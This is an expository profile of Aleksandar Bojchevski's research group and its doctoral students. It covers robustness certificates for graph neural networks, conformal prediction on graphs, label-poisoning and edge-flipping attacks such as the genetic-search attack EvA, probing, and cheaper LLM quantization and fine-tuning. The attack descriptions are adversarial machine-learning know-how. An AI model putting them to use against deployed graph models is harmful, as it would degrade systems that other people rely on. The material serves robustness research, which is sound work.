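# Aleksandar Bojchevski's research group at CISPA and Cologne: its methods and its doctoral students

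## The group, its people and the ideas it builds on

Aleksandar Bojchevski is a professor of computer science at the University of Cologne, where he leads the Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence Lab (TAIL). The lab studies when people can rely on the output of a machine learning model. Much of its work is on graph neural networks, which make predictions about the members of a network, such as the users of a social platform or the proteins in a cell. Since 2023 the group has also regularly published work on conformal prediction, a statistical method that replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers and guarantees how often that set contains the right one. In both areas, the group wants guarantees that still hold when someone has deliberately altered the data.

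### From Munich to Cologne

Bojchevski earned his first degree in Skopje and moved to Munich in 2013 for a master's, according to his alumni page at the Technische Universität München. He stayed for a doctorate with Stephan Günnemann, who heads the university's Data Analytics and Machine Learning group. The faculty accepted his thesis, *Machine Learning on Graphs in the Presence of Noise and Adversaries*, in November 2020. After postdoctoral work in Munich, he joined the faculty of the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Saarbrücken in September 2021. In March 2023 he announced on his website that he would move to Cologne as a tenured professor.

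The move split the group between CISPA and Cologne. Soroush H. Zargarbashi, who has led most of the work on conformal prediction, stayed at CISPA. In mid-2026 CISPA still listed him as a doctoral student, without naming an adviser. The bibliography ML Anthology lists six papers by him from 2023 to 2026, all with Bojchevski as co-author. He is first author of the five on conformal prediction, and the sixth is about attacks on graphs.

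Mohammad Sadegh Akhondzadeh is in Cologne and describes himself as a doctoral student under Bojchevski. He was previously a research assistant at CISPA. He mainly studies attacks on graph models and, since an internship at the chip company Axelera AI, how to run large models more efficiently. He also worked with Zargarbashi on two papers about conformal prediction under attack.

Simone Antonelli became a doctoral student at CISPA in November 2022, advised by Bojchevski, and co-wrote the group's first paper on conformal prediction. His website has no news after April 2023, so his current position is uncertain, though Bojchevski still named him as a collaborator in a talk in July 2026. Vijay Lingam was first author of the group's work on corrupted training labels. By May 2024 he was at the University of Texas at Austin, the affiliation listed for him in *SVFT* (Lingam, Tejaswi and colleagues,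 2024), a paper on fine-tuning that Bojchevski co-wrote. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025), the attack paper, lists Jimin Cao with a Cologne affiliation. Neither Akhondzadeh's website nor Antonelli's CV lists a completed doctoral thesis.

Bojchevski wrote many of the older papers on his list with people outside his own group. Jan Schuchardt, Simon Geisler, Yan Scholten and others from Günnemann's group in Munich kept publishing with him after he left, mostly on certificates and attacks.

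### Trustworthiness as the aim

In *It's a small world*, an interview on CISPA's website (Theobald, 2022), Bojchevski said that models for medicine and other safety-critical uses have to be "absolutely trustworthy". He described himself as both an attacker, who breaks algorithms to expose their weak points, and a defender, who hardens them. His newest research at the time was meant to end the contest between attack and defence by building models with guaranteed robustness. He also counted fairness, privacy, explainability and awareness of uncertainty as parts of trustworthiness, and said he wanted to do much more research on them.

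His thesis illustrates the same worry with Clever Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic. Hans tapped out correct answers with his hoof, but he got them by watching the people around him. A model can likewise score well in the laboratory by relying on an accidental pattern, then fail when the data shift slightly. Bojchevski therefore recommends treating nature as an adversary and testing the worst case even where no attacker exists.

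The Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence Lab still says that models should be robust, uncertainty-aware, privacy-preserving, fair and interpretable as well as accurate, and that guarantees are the way to increase trust in them. The published work is narrower. No title recorded for Bojchevski up to May 2025 in dblp, a computer science bibliography, mentions privacy or fairness. Work on robustness appears throughout the list, and the share on uncertainty has grown since 2023.

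His fullest statement on the wider effects of AI is a page at the end of his thesis, written after the NeurIPS conference began requiring authors to discuss them. He observes that robustness can serve the wrong people, even though it sounds harmless. Someone may have good reasons to hide their age or political affiliation on a social network, and a model that corrects for missing or false data is more likely to uncover it. A robust model would also be more useful than a fragile one to a dictator persecuting the opposition. The same reasoning could be used to defend attacks on face recognition. He also grants that criminals might use the attacks he publishes. He expects a net benefit, but adds that nobody can assess the real impact without the marginalised communities that these systems affect most. He does not discuss catastrophic risk from advanced AI there, and the CISPA interview and the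 lab's pages cover neither that nor AI regulation.

### Graph neural networks and how attackers exploit them

A graph is a set of nodes connected by edges. In a social network, the nodes are users and the edges are friendships, and each node can carry data such as the user's age. Suppose the operator knows whether a few hundred accounts belong to real people or to bots, and wants predictions for the rest. A graph neural network (GNN) makes these predictions in layers. Each layer first transforms every node's data, for example by multiplying it by learned weights and applying a non-linear function, and then combines each node's result with those of its neighbours, for example by averaging. After one layer, a node's representation reflects its direct neighbours; after two, it also reflects its neighbours' neighbours. Because connected users tend to be alike, a GNN can reach high accuracy with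 very few labelled accounts.

The averaging also helps an attacker. With ordinary data, such as photographs, an attacker has to alter the image they want misclassified, but on a graph they can alter other nodes and let the effect spread. The owner of a bot, for example, may be able to disguise it by adding a few friendships elsewhere. In a 2021 talk at NEC Labs Europe, *Provably Robust Machine Learning on Graphs*, Bojchevski cited earlier work from Munich in which changing a handful of edges caused most nodes to be misclassified.

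An evasion attack changes the inputs to a finished model but not the model itself. A poisoning attack changes the data used to train or calibrate the model. Researchers give both kinds of attacker a budget, such as five added or deleted edges, because an attacker with unlimited changes could replace the graph with a different one. The thesis describes how to set realistic budgets as a central open question for almost all of this work. For example, tampering with a security-conscious user's account is harder than tampering with an ordinary one, but the two count equally under most budgets.

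### Certificates and randomized smoothing

Defences that seemed to work have often been broken. In *Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2026), a talk at the mathematics institute ICERM, Bojchevski listed four papers that broke ten, seven, thirteen and seven published defences respectively. A robustness certificate proves that a model's prediction stays the same under every change within the budget, so a cleverer attack cannot overturn it. The proof has to use the structure of the problem, because there are too many possible changes to check one by one. Cora-ML, a standard test network of 2,995 scientific papers and their citations, has about 4.5 million pairs of nodes, and there are roughly 10³¹ ways to choose five of those pairs.

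Bojchevski and Günnemann found such a structure in 2019, in the first certificate against changes to the graph itself. It covers models whose predictions depend on the graph only through personalized PageRank. This quantity describes a random walker who follows edges from node to node and now and then jumps back to the start; it records how often the walker is at each node. A model of this kind computes class scores for every node from the node's own data, then averages them with the PageRank values as weights. If π is the vector of weights for the node in question and H<sub>y</sub> the vector of all nodes' scores for class y, the node's final score for y is the product πᵀH<sub>y</sub>. The certificate needs the smallest lead that the predicted class y* can have over any rival class y on any permitted graph G̃:

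m* = min over G̃ and y ≠ y* of π(G̃)ᵀ(H<sub>y*</sub> − H<sub>y</sub>)

An attacker who adds and deletes edges steers the walker towards nodes that favour the rival. Finding the worst graph is therefore a Markov decision process, a well-understood problem in which one picks an action at each node to get the best long-run total. When the budget limits the changes at each node, a standard algorithm finds the exact answer in polynomial time. The prediction is safe if m* is positive, and the worst graph is a working attack if m* is negative. A budget for the whole graph makes the problem NP-hard, and the method then gives only a lower bound on m*.

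Most GNNs do not have this PageRank form, so in 2020 Bojchevski, Johannes Gasteiger (then Klicpera) and Günnemann used randomized smoothing for them, which treats the model as a black box. The method runs the model on many randomly altered copies of the input and takes the majority vote as the prediction. Two inputs that differ in a few places produce largely the same random copies, so their vote shares cannot differ much. To certify the prediction, the method considers the least favourable model that fits the observed vote and checks whether the winning class would still have more than half of the votes on every input within the budget.

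Earlier versions for binary data flipped ones and zeros with the same probability, which works poorly for graphs. Cora-ML has 8,416 edges, so flipping each of its 4.5 million possible entries with a probability of 1% would add about 45,000 false ones. The 2020 method uses two probabilities, a small p₊ for turning a zero into a one and a large p₋ for turning a one into a zero. In a test on node attributes, flipping everything with probability 0.1 certified a common GNN against about two changes per node on average. With p₊ = 0.01 and p₋ = 0.6, the average rose to 10 deletions or 3.4 additions. The new method also needs far less computation, because the amount depends on the size of the budget and no longer on the size of the input. On ImageNet images, it took 2.5 milliseconds to match guarantees that had taken an older method four days.

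These guarantees apply only to the smoothed model, not to the original, and they are statistical. The experiments drew a million random copies per certificate for a confidence of 99%. None of the three GNNs tested was really robust to changed edges. Added edges were the hardest to certify against, since a paper in Cora-ML has only about six connections and a few false ones can outweigh them. The results were weak partly because both certificates examine one node at a time, which assumes that an attacker can alter the graph differently for each target. A real attacker has to choose a single altered graph. Schuchardt, Bojchevski and others corrected this in 2021 with a collective certificate, which limits how many nodes one altered graph can change the predictions for and gives much stronger results.

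### Conformal prediction

A certificate shows whether an attacker can change an answer, but the unchanged answer may still be wrong. The model's confidence is little help, because most models are poorly calibrated, and the share of correct answers among predictions made with 90% confidence can be far above or below 90%. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk developed in the late 1990s, addresses this by using held-out examples whose true labels are known. The user picks an error rate α, and the method returns sets of labels that contain the true one with probability at least 1 − α. The following example uses 99 held-out examples and α = 0.1.

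1. Choose a conformity score s(x, y), a number that is higher the better label y fits input x. The probability that the model assigns to y will do.
2. Compute the score of the true label for each of the 99 examples, which form the calibration set, and sort the results. The threshold q is the 10th smallest.
3. For a new input, keep every label with a score of at least q.

A driving model might assign 60% to "stop", 30% to "yield" and the remaining 10% to "go" and "turn". If q is 0.2, the prediction set is "stop" and "yield".

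Together, the 99 calibration scores and the score of the new input's true label make 100 scores. If the new example is of the same kind as the others, its score is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks. The set misses the true label only when that score is below q, which puts it among the 10 lowest. The chance of a miss is therefore 10%, or less if some scores are tied, so coverage is at least 90%. For n calibration examples, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. At α = 0.1, k is zero with fewer than nine examples, and the set must keep every label to guarantee coverage. Some papers, such as *Conformal Predictions for Probabilistically Robust Scalable Machine Learning Classification* (2024), use low scores for a good fit, in which case the 90th smallest calibration score is an upper limit.

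This argument holds however accurate the model is. Zargarbashi told Koltermann (2023) in *CISPA researchers test new method for uncertainty quantification in machine learning applications* that the method works even for a model that is right 60% of the time. Random scores would also reach 90% coverage, but only by keeping about nine labels in ten. A poor model produces larger sets, so researchers compare methods by average set size at equal coverage. The guarantee is an average over all inputs, so coverage can be 100% for one group of patients and 80% for another while the total stays at 90%.

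The argument depends on exchangeability, meaning that calibration and test examples could swap places without changing their joint probability. This makes all the ranks equally likely. Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independent draws from a single distribution, but it can still fail on graphs and under attack. When new nodes join a network after calibration, they change the neighbourhoods from which a GNN computes its scores, so the old scores are no longer comparable with the new ones. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski have worked on that problem since 2023. An attacker who alters a test input can push the true label's score below q. *Robust yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) bounds how far such an attack can move the score.

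## Attacking, probing and compressing models

An attack gives an upper limit on a model's robustness, and a certificate gives a lower one. If researchers test a defence with weak attacks, the upper limit is too high and the defence looks more robust than it is. Much of Akhondzadeh's doctoral work is on finding stronger attacks and fairer tests. It follows a study from Munich that Bojchevski co-wrote and Akhondzadeh was not involved in.

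### Attacks fitted to the defence

Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, surveyed 49 published defences for GNNs. Nearly all had been tested only with non-adaptive attacks, which are designed against an ordinary GNN and ignore the defence. Before running any experiments, the researchers chose seven defences of different kinds, usually the most cited of each kind. They then designed a separate attack for each defence.

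Jaccard-GCN, for example, deletes edges between nodes whose data have little in common, because earlier attacks tended to insert such edges. An attacker who knows this adds only edges that pass the filter. Building a first working attack took about half an hour for Jaccard-GCN and three days for SVD-GCN. SVD-GCN replaces the matrix of edges with a simplified, low-rank version in which most false edges disappear. The gradients through this step are too unstable to guide an attacker, so the researchers estimated how much of each possible edge would survive the simplification and weighted the edges accordingly, which gave them usable gradients. Changing 2% of the edges in the citation network Cora-ML then reduced SVD-GCN's accuracy to below 24%.

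To compare defences across budgets, the authors plotted accuracy against the number of changed edges. For attacks on the whole test set, they measured the area between this curve and the accuracy of a model that ignores the edges. Once the curve drops below that line, a defender would do better to use the model that ignores the edges. Adaptive attacks reduced robustness, measured as the area under such curves, by 40% on average. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended graph convolutional network (GCN), the standard GNN, even though the authors had tuned each defence in its favour. Two kept some advantage in some settings, but less than their inventors had reported.

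These attackers knew everything about the model. Most tests used two small citation networks because few of the defences can handle larger graphs. The authors released their altered graphs as a minimum test for new defences. The test can prove that a defence is weak, but passing it is little evidence of strength. For example, SVD-GCN would have partly passed if the collection had lacked the graphs made specifically against it.

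### Corrupted training labels

In *Rethinking Label Poisoning for GNNs*, Lingam, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024) moved from attacks on edges to attacks on labels. Labels often come from crowd workers or other non-experts, and a malicious contributor can submit wrong ones. Each label matters more when a graph has few of them. They tried every possible single-label flip on a 93-node piece of Cora-ML with 19 training labels, and the worst flip lowered accuracy from 81% to 64% on average.

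Tests of defences had assumed too weak an attacker. Tests of label poisoning, the authors found, had mostly assumed too weak a defender. They identified six flaws:

- The validation set, which serves to choose a model's settings, was much larger than the training set, for example 500 nodes against 140. A real defender would train on those extra labels.
- Papers did not report how much results varied between random splits of the data.
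- Researchers attacked only models without defences.
- They gave every class the same number of labelled nodes, although real classes differ in size.
- They kept the model's default settings, which other people had tuned on clean labels.
- They left the validation labels clean, although a defender with clean labels could simply train on those and ignore the poisoned ones.

Random splits alone weakened the learned attacks by up to 17 percentage points. Trying just 20 settings of the model was enough to make the attack with the best published results no better than random flips when it could change 5% or 15% of the labels. Poisoning the validation labels as well made all the attacks stronger again. Correcting every flaw reduced the effect of the strongest earlier attack on Cora-ML by about 9 points on average. The workshop version, *Pitfalls in Evaluating GNNs Under Label Poisoning Attacks*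 (2023), had reported differences of up to 19 points on the same network.

The group then designed its own attacks. Finding the worst labels is hard because the attacker would have to retrain the model for every possible choice. The more successful attack replaces the GNN with a linear model, which averages each node's data over its neighbourhood and fits a regression to the labels. A regression has a closed-form solution, so the scores for the test nodes are a fixed matrix M multiplied by the matrix of training labels H:

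Ŷ = MH

The attacker looks for the H that gives the true classes of the test nodes the lowest total score while changing no more labels than the budget allows. Both the goal and the limits are linear. The authors proved that allowing fractional labels during the calculation still produces whole labels at the end, so a standard solver quickly finds the exact optimum. If the attacker decides in advance which wrong label each node would get, each flip has a fixed effect on the total, and the attacker can pick the most harmful flips without a solver.

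The second attack trains the real GNN for 15 steps and computes how changing the labels would affect test accuracy through this training. Mujkanovic and colleagues had found that such tailored attacks work better when changing edges, but when changing labels, the linear shortcut was stronger on average.

The attacks also became stronger when they could flip labels only between two classes, even though this restriction only removes options. This is apparently because unrestricted attacks overfit, exploiting quirks of the regression that the defender's model does not share. With 30% of the labels open to change, replacing the regression's loss function with the one that defenders normally use restored 9.9 points of accuracy under the unrestricted attack but removed a further 2.2 points under the two-class attack. The paper also proves that, among random flips, those between two classes do the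 most damage, but it has no such proof for optimised attacks.

On ogbn-arxiv, a network of about 169,000 papers, poisoning 5% of the training labels with the two-class linear attack reduced a GCN's accuracy to 48.2%. The best earlier attack reduced it to 55.6%, and random flips reduced it to 66.9%. The largest gain over earlier attacks is about 8% according to the abstract, but about 13% according to the results section. RTGNN, a defence whose developers had reported good results with up to 40% wrong labels, lost much of its accuracy when 10% were poisoned. The main experiments assume that the attacker knows the true labels of the test nodes, which is unlikely in practice, but the linear attack worked almost as well when it used a model's predictions instead.

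Lingam and colleagues called for better defences and for certificates, and others have since begun to develop both. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) offers certificates. *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (2026) proposes a defence that tries to detect poisoned labels and trains the model against them, but still describes label poisoning on graphs as underexplored.

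### Searching for harmful edges

An attacker can only add or remove whole edges in a graph. Most attacks treat each edge as a number between zero and one, follow the gradient of a loss function, and convert the result back into whole edges at the end. The gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to one edge, which may be the opposite of the effect of adding or removing it completely. The gradient also misses interactions, since two changes that are each harmless can do damage together. Because accuracy has no useful gradient, these attacks have to optimise a substitute for it.

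In *EvA*, Akhondzadeh and colleagues avoid gradients with a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidate solutions by selection and random variation. Each candidate is a list of node pairs to flip, where flipping removes an existing edge or adds a missing one. The standard setup keeps 1,024 candidates and runs for 500 rounds:

1. Apply each candidate's flips to the graph, run the model, and record its accuracy on the nodes under attack. Lower accuracy means a better candidate.
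2. Keep the best candidates. Choose parents for new ones by drawing two at random and taking the better.
3. Cut the parents' lists at random points and join the pieces into a new list.
4. Replace a few entries at random. Each replacement must involve a node under attack, preferably one that the model still classifies correctly, because further flips at a misclassified node would waste budget.

EvA stores a candidate with 75 flips as 75 numbers, so for a population of fixed size, the memory for candidates grows in proportion to the budget. A gradient attack needs a value for every node pair, and the version of Cora-ML in these tests has about 3.9 million pairs. Its memory grows with the square of the number of nodes unless it works through the pairs in blocks. EvA also needs memory to run the model on the altered graphs, but it can use less by processing fewer graphs at a time, which takes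 longer.

The main baseline for EvA is PRBCD, a block-wise gradient attack from 2021 that Bojchevski co-developed. Across the experiments, EvA lowered accuracy by about 11% more on average than the best earlier attack. The table gives results for a GCN, with the attack budget shown as a share of the edges attached to the targeted nodes. Without an attack, accuracy on Cora-ML was 81%.

| Network | Budget | Accuracy after PRBCD | Accuracy after EvA |
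|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 2% | 73.2% | 69.0% |
| Cora-ML | 5% | 66.5% | 53.0% |
| Cora-ML | 10% | 58.5% | 42.0% |
| Citeseer | 10% | 74.3% | 58.3% |
| PubMed | 10% | 55.5% | 42.9% |

Most of the gain comes from scoring candidates by accuracy instead of a conventional loss function. On Cora-ML with a 5% budget, a basic genetic search with a conventional loss left accuracy at 78.9%. Better mutations alone reduced it to 72.5%, scoring by accuracy alone reduced it to 54.0%, and the two together reduced it to 53.0%.

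The advantage is smaller elsewhere. EvA was only about two points ahead on a network of computer products sold by Amazon at a 10% budget, and on Cora-ML at 15% when the test nodes were already in the graph during training. The authors consider that training setting misleading, because a model could resist any attack by memorising the clean graph. On ogbn-arxiv, plain EvA was slightly weaker than PRBCD at a 1% budget. There the search needs a divide-and-conquer step, which attacks small groups of nodes one after another. This step also improved PRBCD, but EvA was stronger when both used it.

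EvA can also attack guarantees, because a genetic algorithm can optimize any objective that the attacker can compute. One version reduces the number of nodes with a certificate from randomized smoothing. Scoring a candidate this way normally takes many random copies of the graph, so the attack reuses copies of the clean graph and redraws only the edges that the candidate changes. On Cora-ML, with certificates against up to three deleted edges, a 5% budget pushed certified accuracy, the share of nodes whose prediction is both correct and certified, below the accuracy of a model that ignores edges. The smoothed model's ordinary accuracy did not change, so an operator who checked it on labelled data would not notice the attack. The certificates remain valid, because they cover changes to whatever graph the model receives, which in this case the attacker has already altered.

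Another version of EvA attacks conformal prediction by searching for the edge changes that minimise coverage. Calibration and test nodes pass information along the same edges, so a change can shift both sets of scores, and the attacker tries to make them differ. The attacker does not know which nodes the defender will use for calibration, but they are a random part of the unlabelled nodes, so EvA calibrates on all of those. Coverage on Cora-ML dropped quickly as the attack budget grew, and more slowly for an adversarially trained model. EvA can also enlarge the prediction sets until they are of little use. According to the paper, no earlier attack on graph structure was known to break conformal prediction for nodes that arrive after training.

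EvA needs no access to the model's weights or gradients. It needs only the predicted labels to lower overall accuracy, though an attack on a single node also uses the model's scores. The attacker must be able to submit many altered graphs, about half a million for 1,024 candidates over 500 rounds. The attacker must also know the true labels of the nodes under attack, because EvA scores candidates by accuracy, and the attack on coverage requires the calibration nodes' labels as well. Few outsiders could meet these conditions on a social network, but an operator testing its own model could. The authors concede that so many runs can be unrealistic and leave a more efficient version to future work.

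They did test some more realistic restrictions. In one experiment on ogbn-arxiv, the attacker controlled 1,000 random nodes, like someone who had bought 1,000 accounts, and tried to harm 1,500 others. With a 1% budget, EvA reduced accuracy to 59.3% and PRBCD reduced it to 64.9%, but with a 5% budget the difference was less than one point. *GraphTextack* (Ma, Trivedi and Koutra, 2026) has since used evolutionary search for a related attack that inserts new nodes with text into graphs. The attack needs no access to the model's internals and outperformed 12 other methods on five datasets.

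### Reading a model's internal vectors

Attacks reveal where a model fails but give little information about what it has learned. Akhondzadeh, Lingam and Bojchevski studied what models learn in *Probing Graph Representations* (2023), mainly using models that predict properties of molecules. Each layer of such a model turns a molecule into a vector of numbers. A probe is a simple classifier used to test whether a known property, such as the presence of an aromatic ring, can be predicted from this vector.

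To build a probe, the researcher runs the trained model on a separate set of molecules, saves the vectors from one layer, and pairs each vector with the molecular property being studied. The researcher then trains the probe on some of these pairs, and its accuracy on the rest indicates how easily the property can be read from that layer. Software can compute many chemical properties from a molecule's structure, so the pairs often need no human labelling. The method works for GNNs and for graph transformers, which use the attention mechanism of language models, and researchers can also use it to examine the attention weights.

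A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. Testing that would require altering the information inside the model and checking whether the predictions change. A failed probe is also ambiguous, because the layer may encode the property in a form that a simple classifier cannot detect. A more powerful probe would find more, but it might be computing the property from other information in the vector.

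### Cheaper language models

Two other papers by group members are about the resources needed to run and adapt large language models. They contain no guarantees about the models' behavior.

The first came out of Akhondzadeh's connection with Axelera AI. It concerns quantization, which means storing a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. Four bits allow only 16 values, so a single outlier can ruin the result. If most numbers lie between −1 and 1 but one is 100, 16 evenly spaced values from −100 to 100 are about 13 apart, and almost all the detail in the smaller numbers is lost.

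*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) deals with outliers by rotating the vectors inside the model. A rotation can turn (100, 0, 0, 0) into (50, 50, 50, 50), which is much easier to store. A matching rotation of the weights cancels the effect, so the model's output stays the same apart from rounding. A 4-bit version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters kept 99% of its performance on tasks it was given no examples of.

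Akhondzadeh, Bojchevski and colleagues (2025), in *KurTail*, learn the rotation. They choose it to reduce kurtosis, a measure of how extreme the outliers are:

κ = E[(x − μ)⁴] / σ⁴

Here μ is the mean of the values x, and σ is their standard deviation. Because of the fourth power, a few extreme values dominate the result. KurTail stores the model's weights, its activations (the values it computes as it runs) and its cache of earlier text in four bits. Compared with QuaRot, KurTail improved accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, by 13.3% and lowered perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text, by 15.5%. Its lead over SpinQuant, which also learns rotations, was smaller, at 2.6% on MMLU and 2.9% on perplexity. Those two methods differ more in the hardware they need. KurTail works on one layer at a time, so it can learn the rotations for Llama 3 70B on a single GPU, whereas SpinQuant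 needs at least four Nvidia H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

The second paper, *SVFT*, is about fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to a new task. Adjusting every weight is expensive, so Lingam and colleagues leave each weight matrix W as it is and add a small correction. They first split W into its singular vectors, pairs of input and output directions that together describe what the matrix does. The correction combines these directions:

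ΔW = Σ m<sub>ij</sub> u<sub>i</sub>v<sub>j</sub>ᵀ

The u<sub>i</sub> and v<sub>j</sub> are the left and right singular vectors of W. The sum runs over a small set of pairs (i, j) chosen in advance, and training adjusts only the numbers m<sub>ij</sub>. SVFT recovered up to 96% of the performance of full fine-tuning while training 0.006% to 0.25% of the parameters. Earlier methods recovered at most 85% while training 0.03% to 0.8% of them.

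## Conformal prediction on graphs and with uncertain probabilities

A random split makes calibration and test examples exchangeable when a model classifies photographs one at a time. This is less obvious on a graph, because a calibration node's score may depend on test nodes among its neighbours. In two papers, the first with Antonelli, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski work out when conformal prediction's coverage guarantee still holds.

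### Graphs that stay the same

*Conformal Prediction Sets for Graph Neural Networks* (Zargarbashi, Antonelli and Bojchevski, 2023) proved that ordinary conformal prediction is valid in the transductive case. In this case, the graph is fixed and the GNN has access to every node's data and edges during training, but only to the labels of the training and validation nodes.

Suppose the researcher picks the calibration nodes at random from the nodes not used for training. The GNN receives the same kind of information about calibration and test nodes, so it cannot treat them differently. The order of the nodes does not matter either, since renumbering them only renumbers the outputs. After training, each of these nodes has a fixed score for its true label, whichever group it ends up in. The calibration scores are then a random sample from one fixed list, and a test node's score is equally likely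 to take any rank among them.

This argument holds however the nodes influence one another, but it requires the random choice of nodes. If an operator labelled only its most active users, the guarantee would not extend to the others.

Huang, Jin and colleagues reached the same conclusion at about the same time in *Uncertainty Quantification over Graph with Conformalized Graph Neural Networks* (2023). They also derived the exact distribution of coverage over a finite group of test nodes, which helps a user decide how many nodes to set aside for calibration. Both groups' findings contradict Clarkson's *Distribution Free Prediction Sets for Node Classification* (2023), which, according to Zargarbashi and colleagues, assumed that exchangeability fails even on a fixed graph.

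### Mixing a node's scores with its neighbours' scores

A better conformity score gives smaller prediction sets. Using the label's probability as the score tends to give hard examples too little coverage and easy ones too much. Adaptive prediction sets (APS), an older method, adds up the probabilities of all labels ranked above a given label, plus a random fraction of that label's own probability. The score is minus this sum, and adding 1 puts it between 0 and 1 without changing any prediction set. If a GNN gives a paper's most likely topic 60% and the next one 30%, and the random fraction is one third, the second topic then scores 1 − (0.6 + 0.1) = 0.3.

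Diffusion Adaptive Prediction Sets (DAPS), the method that Zargarbashi and colleagues proposed, mix this score with the average score of the same label among the node's neighbours:

ŝ(v, y) = (1 − λ) s(v, y) + (λ / |N<sub>v</sub>|) Σ<sub>u ∈ N<sub>v</sub></sub> s(u, y)

Here N<sub>v</sub> is the set of neighbours of node v, and λ sets their weight. If the neighbours' average score for the second topic is 0.85 and λ is 0.5, the new score is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.575. With a threshold of 0.5, the topic would now enter the prediction set. The method also updates the calibration nodes' scores this way and computes the threshold from the new scores. Because it applies one rule to all nodes, the scores remain exchangeable and the guarantee still holds.

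Mixing relies on homophily, the tendency of neighbours to have the same label. Suppose every edge joins two nodes whose true label probabilities differ by at most Δ. The paper proves that averaging the model's probabilities then brings a node's prediction closer to the truth if its neighbours' mean error plus Δ is smaller than its own error. The proof gives no such guarantee for a node that the model already predicts better than its neighbours.

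The experiments used 20 labelled nodes per class for training, and calibration sets as large as the training sets. Coverage targets depended on the model's accuracy, because a 90% target is uninformative for a model that is right 97% of the time. The table compares DAPS with APS for a GCN. A correct single-label set contains only the true label, so an operator could process such a case without human review.

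| Network | Homophily | Target coverage | Change in average set size | Change in share of correct single-label sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 79% | 94.0% | −0.50 | +9 points |
| PubMed | 80% | 93.0% | +0.02 | −1 point |
| Citeseer | 95% | 94.5% | −0.40 | +10 points |
| Coauthor CS | 81% | 96.9% | −1.03 | +13 points |
| Coauthor Physics | 93% | 97.3% | −0.22 | +9 points |
| Amazon Computers | 78% | 93.3% | −0.77 | +19 points |
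| Amazon Photo | 83% | 96.3% | −0.48 | +16 points |

Coverage matched the target throughout. RAPS, a variant of APS that penalises unlikely labels, also reduced set size on four of the seven networks, but it lowered the share of correct single-label sets on all of them. DAPS barely changed the model's accuracy, so its gains came from better scores for labels other than the top one. DAPS also works when a cloud service returns only the top label. APS produces very large sets in that case, while DAPS recovers some of the missing information from the neighbours' predictions.

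Mixing brought no benefit on PubMed, even though its homophily is about the same as that of Coauthor CS, so homophily alone does not predict the benefit. Mixing can do harm when homophily is low. For example, if fraudsters mostly deal with honest customers, their neighbours' scores favour the wrong label. Coverage stays at the target because the calibration nodes' scores are distorted in the same way, but the sets can grow. On ogbn-arxiv, which has a homophily of 66%, DAPS brought only a marginal improvement, and RAPS gave smaller sets. A user who sees no benefit while tuning the method can set λ to zero, which turns mixing off.

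Others have since tried to depend less on neighbours. *Similarity-Navigated Conformal Prediction for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) also uses the scores of similar nodes that share no edge. On ogbn-products, a network of 2.4 million products, its prediction sets averaged 7.68 labels, compared with 14.92 for APS. *HeAD-CP* (2026) adapts diffused scores to graphs in which neighbours often have different labels.

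Huang and colleagues replaced the fixed average with a second GNN, which takes the first one's predictions as input and learns to correct them so that the prediction sets become smaller. To train it, they set aside part of the calibration data, split it into a simulated calibration set and a simulated test set, and minimised a smooth approximation of the prediction sets' size. The second network can learn more complex relationships than similarity between neighbours, but it needs labelled nodes and training time, while DAPS has only one number to tune.

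At 95% coverage, Huang and colleagues' correction reduced the average prediction set from 3.80 labels to 1.76 on Cora, from 3.86 to 0.99 on Citeseer and from 1.60 to 1.29 on PubMed. An average below one means some sets were empty. These figures are not comparable with those for DAPS, because Huang and colleagues trained on 20% of the nodes and used up to 1,000 for calibration.

### Graphs that grow

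In the inductive case, nodes arrive after calibration and change the calibration scores, so the old threshold is out of date. For example, a new paper changes the score of a calibration paper it cites.

Clarkson's method for this setting gives weight only to calibration nodes close to the test node. Most graphs have few edges per node and few labels, so a test node often has no calibration nodes nearby. In a test on Cora-ML with 5.2% of the nodes in the calibration set, Zargarbashi and colleagues found that the method could not produce a prediction set for 79% of test nodes. Even with half of the nodes in the calibration set, it failed for 19.5%.

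Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2024), in *Conformal Inductive Graph Neural Networks*, keep all the calibration nodes and update their scores:

1. Add the new node and its edges, and run the trained GNN on the current graph.
2. Recompute the calibration nodes' scores for their true labels and take a new threshold from them.
3. Keep every label of the new node whose score reaches this threshold.

The procedure requires no retraining. It is valid if nodes are equally likely to arrive in any order, because a later node is then as likely to attach to a calibration node as to a test node, and the resulting changes in scores affect both groups alike. The guarantee holds whether the user asks for a prediction when a node arrives or at any later time, provided the user chooses that time without looking at the prediction sets. Someone who watched a node's sets over several weeks and reported the smallest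 would get lower coverage than the guarantee states.

Graphs in which all orders of nodes are equally likely are either empty or dense, meaning that the number of edges grows with the square of the number of nodes. Real networks are usually much sparser, so the paper also covers graphs that grow by one edge at a time, with all orders of edges equally likely. A node then appears with its first edge, so well-connected nodes tend to arrive early and are over-represented in the calibration set. To correct for this, the method weights each calibration node by 1 divided by its number of edges when computing the threshold.

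The authors simulated both kinds of growth on seven networks, with a GCN and a coverage target of 90%, and predicted each node's label when it arrived. When nodes arrived in random order, coverage missed the target by 2.7 to 6.4 percentage points with the old threshold and by 0.04 to 1.3 points with recomputed scores. When edges arrived in random order, coverage missed the target by 3.5 to 7.8 points with the old threshold, by 1.6 to 5.7 with recomputed scores without weights, and by 0.3 to 3.0 with recomputed scores and weights.

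The old threshold gave too much coverage in these tests. The paper counts this as a failure because the sets were larger than necessary and because an operator without the true labels could not have known whether coverage would rise or fall. The weighted method was much closer to the target but still missed it by about two to three points on five of the seven networks.

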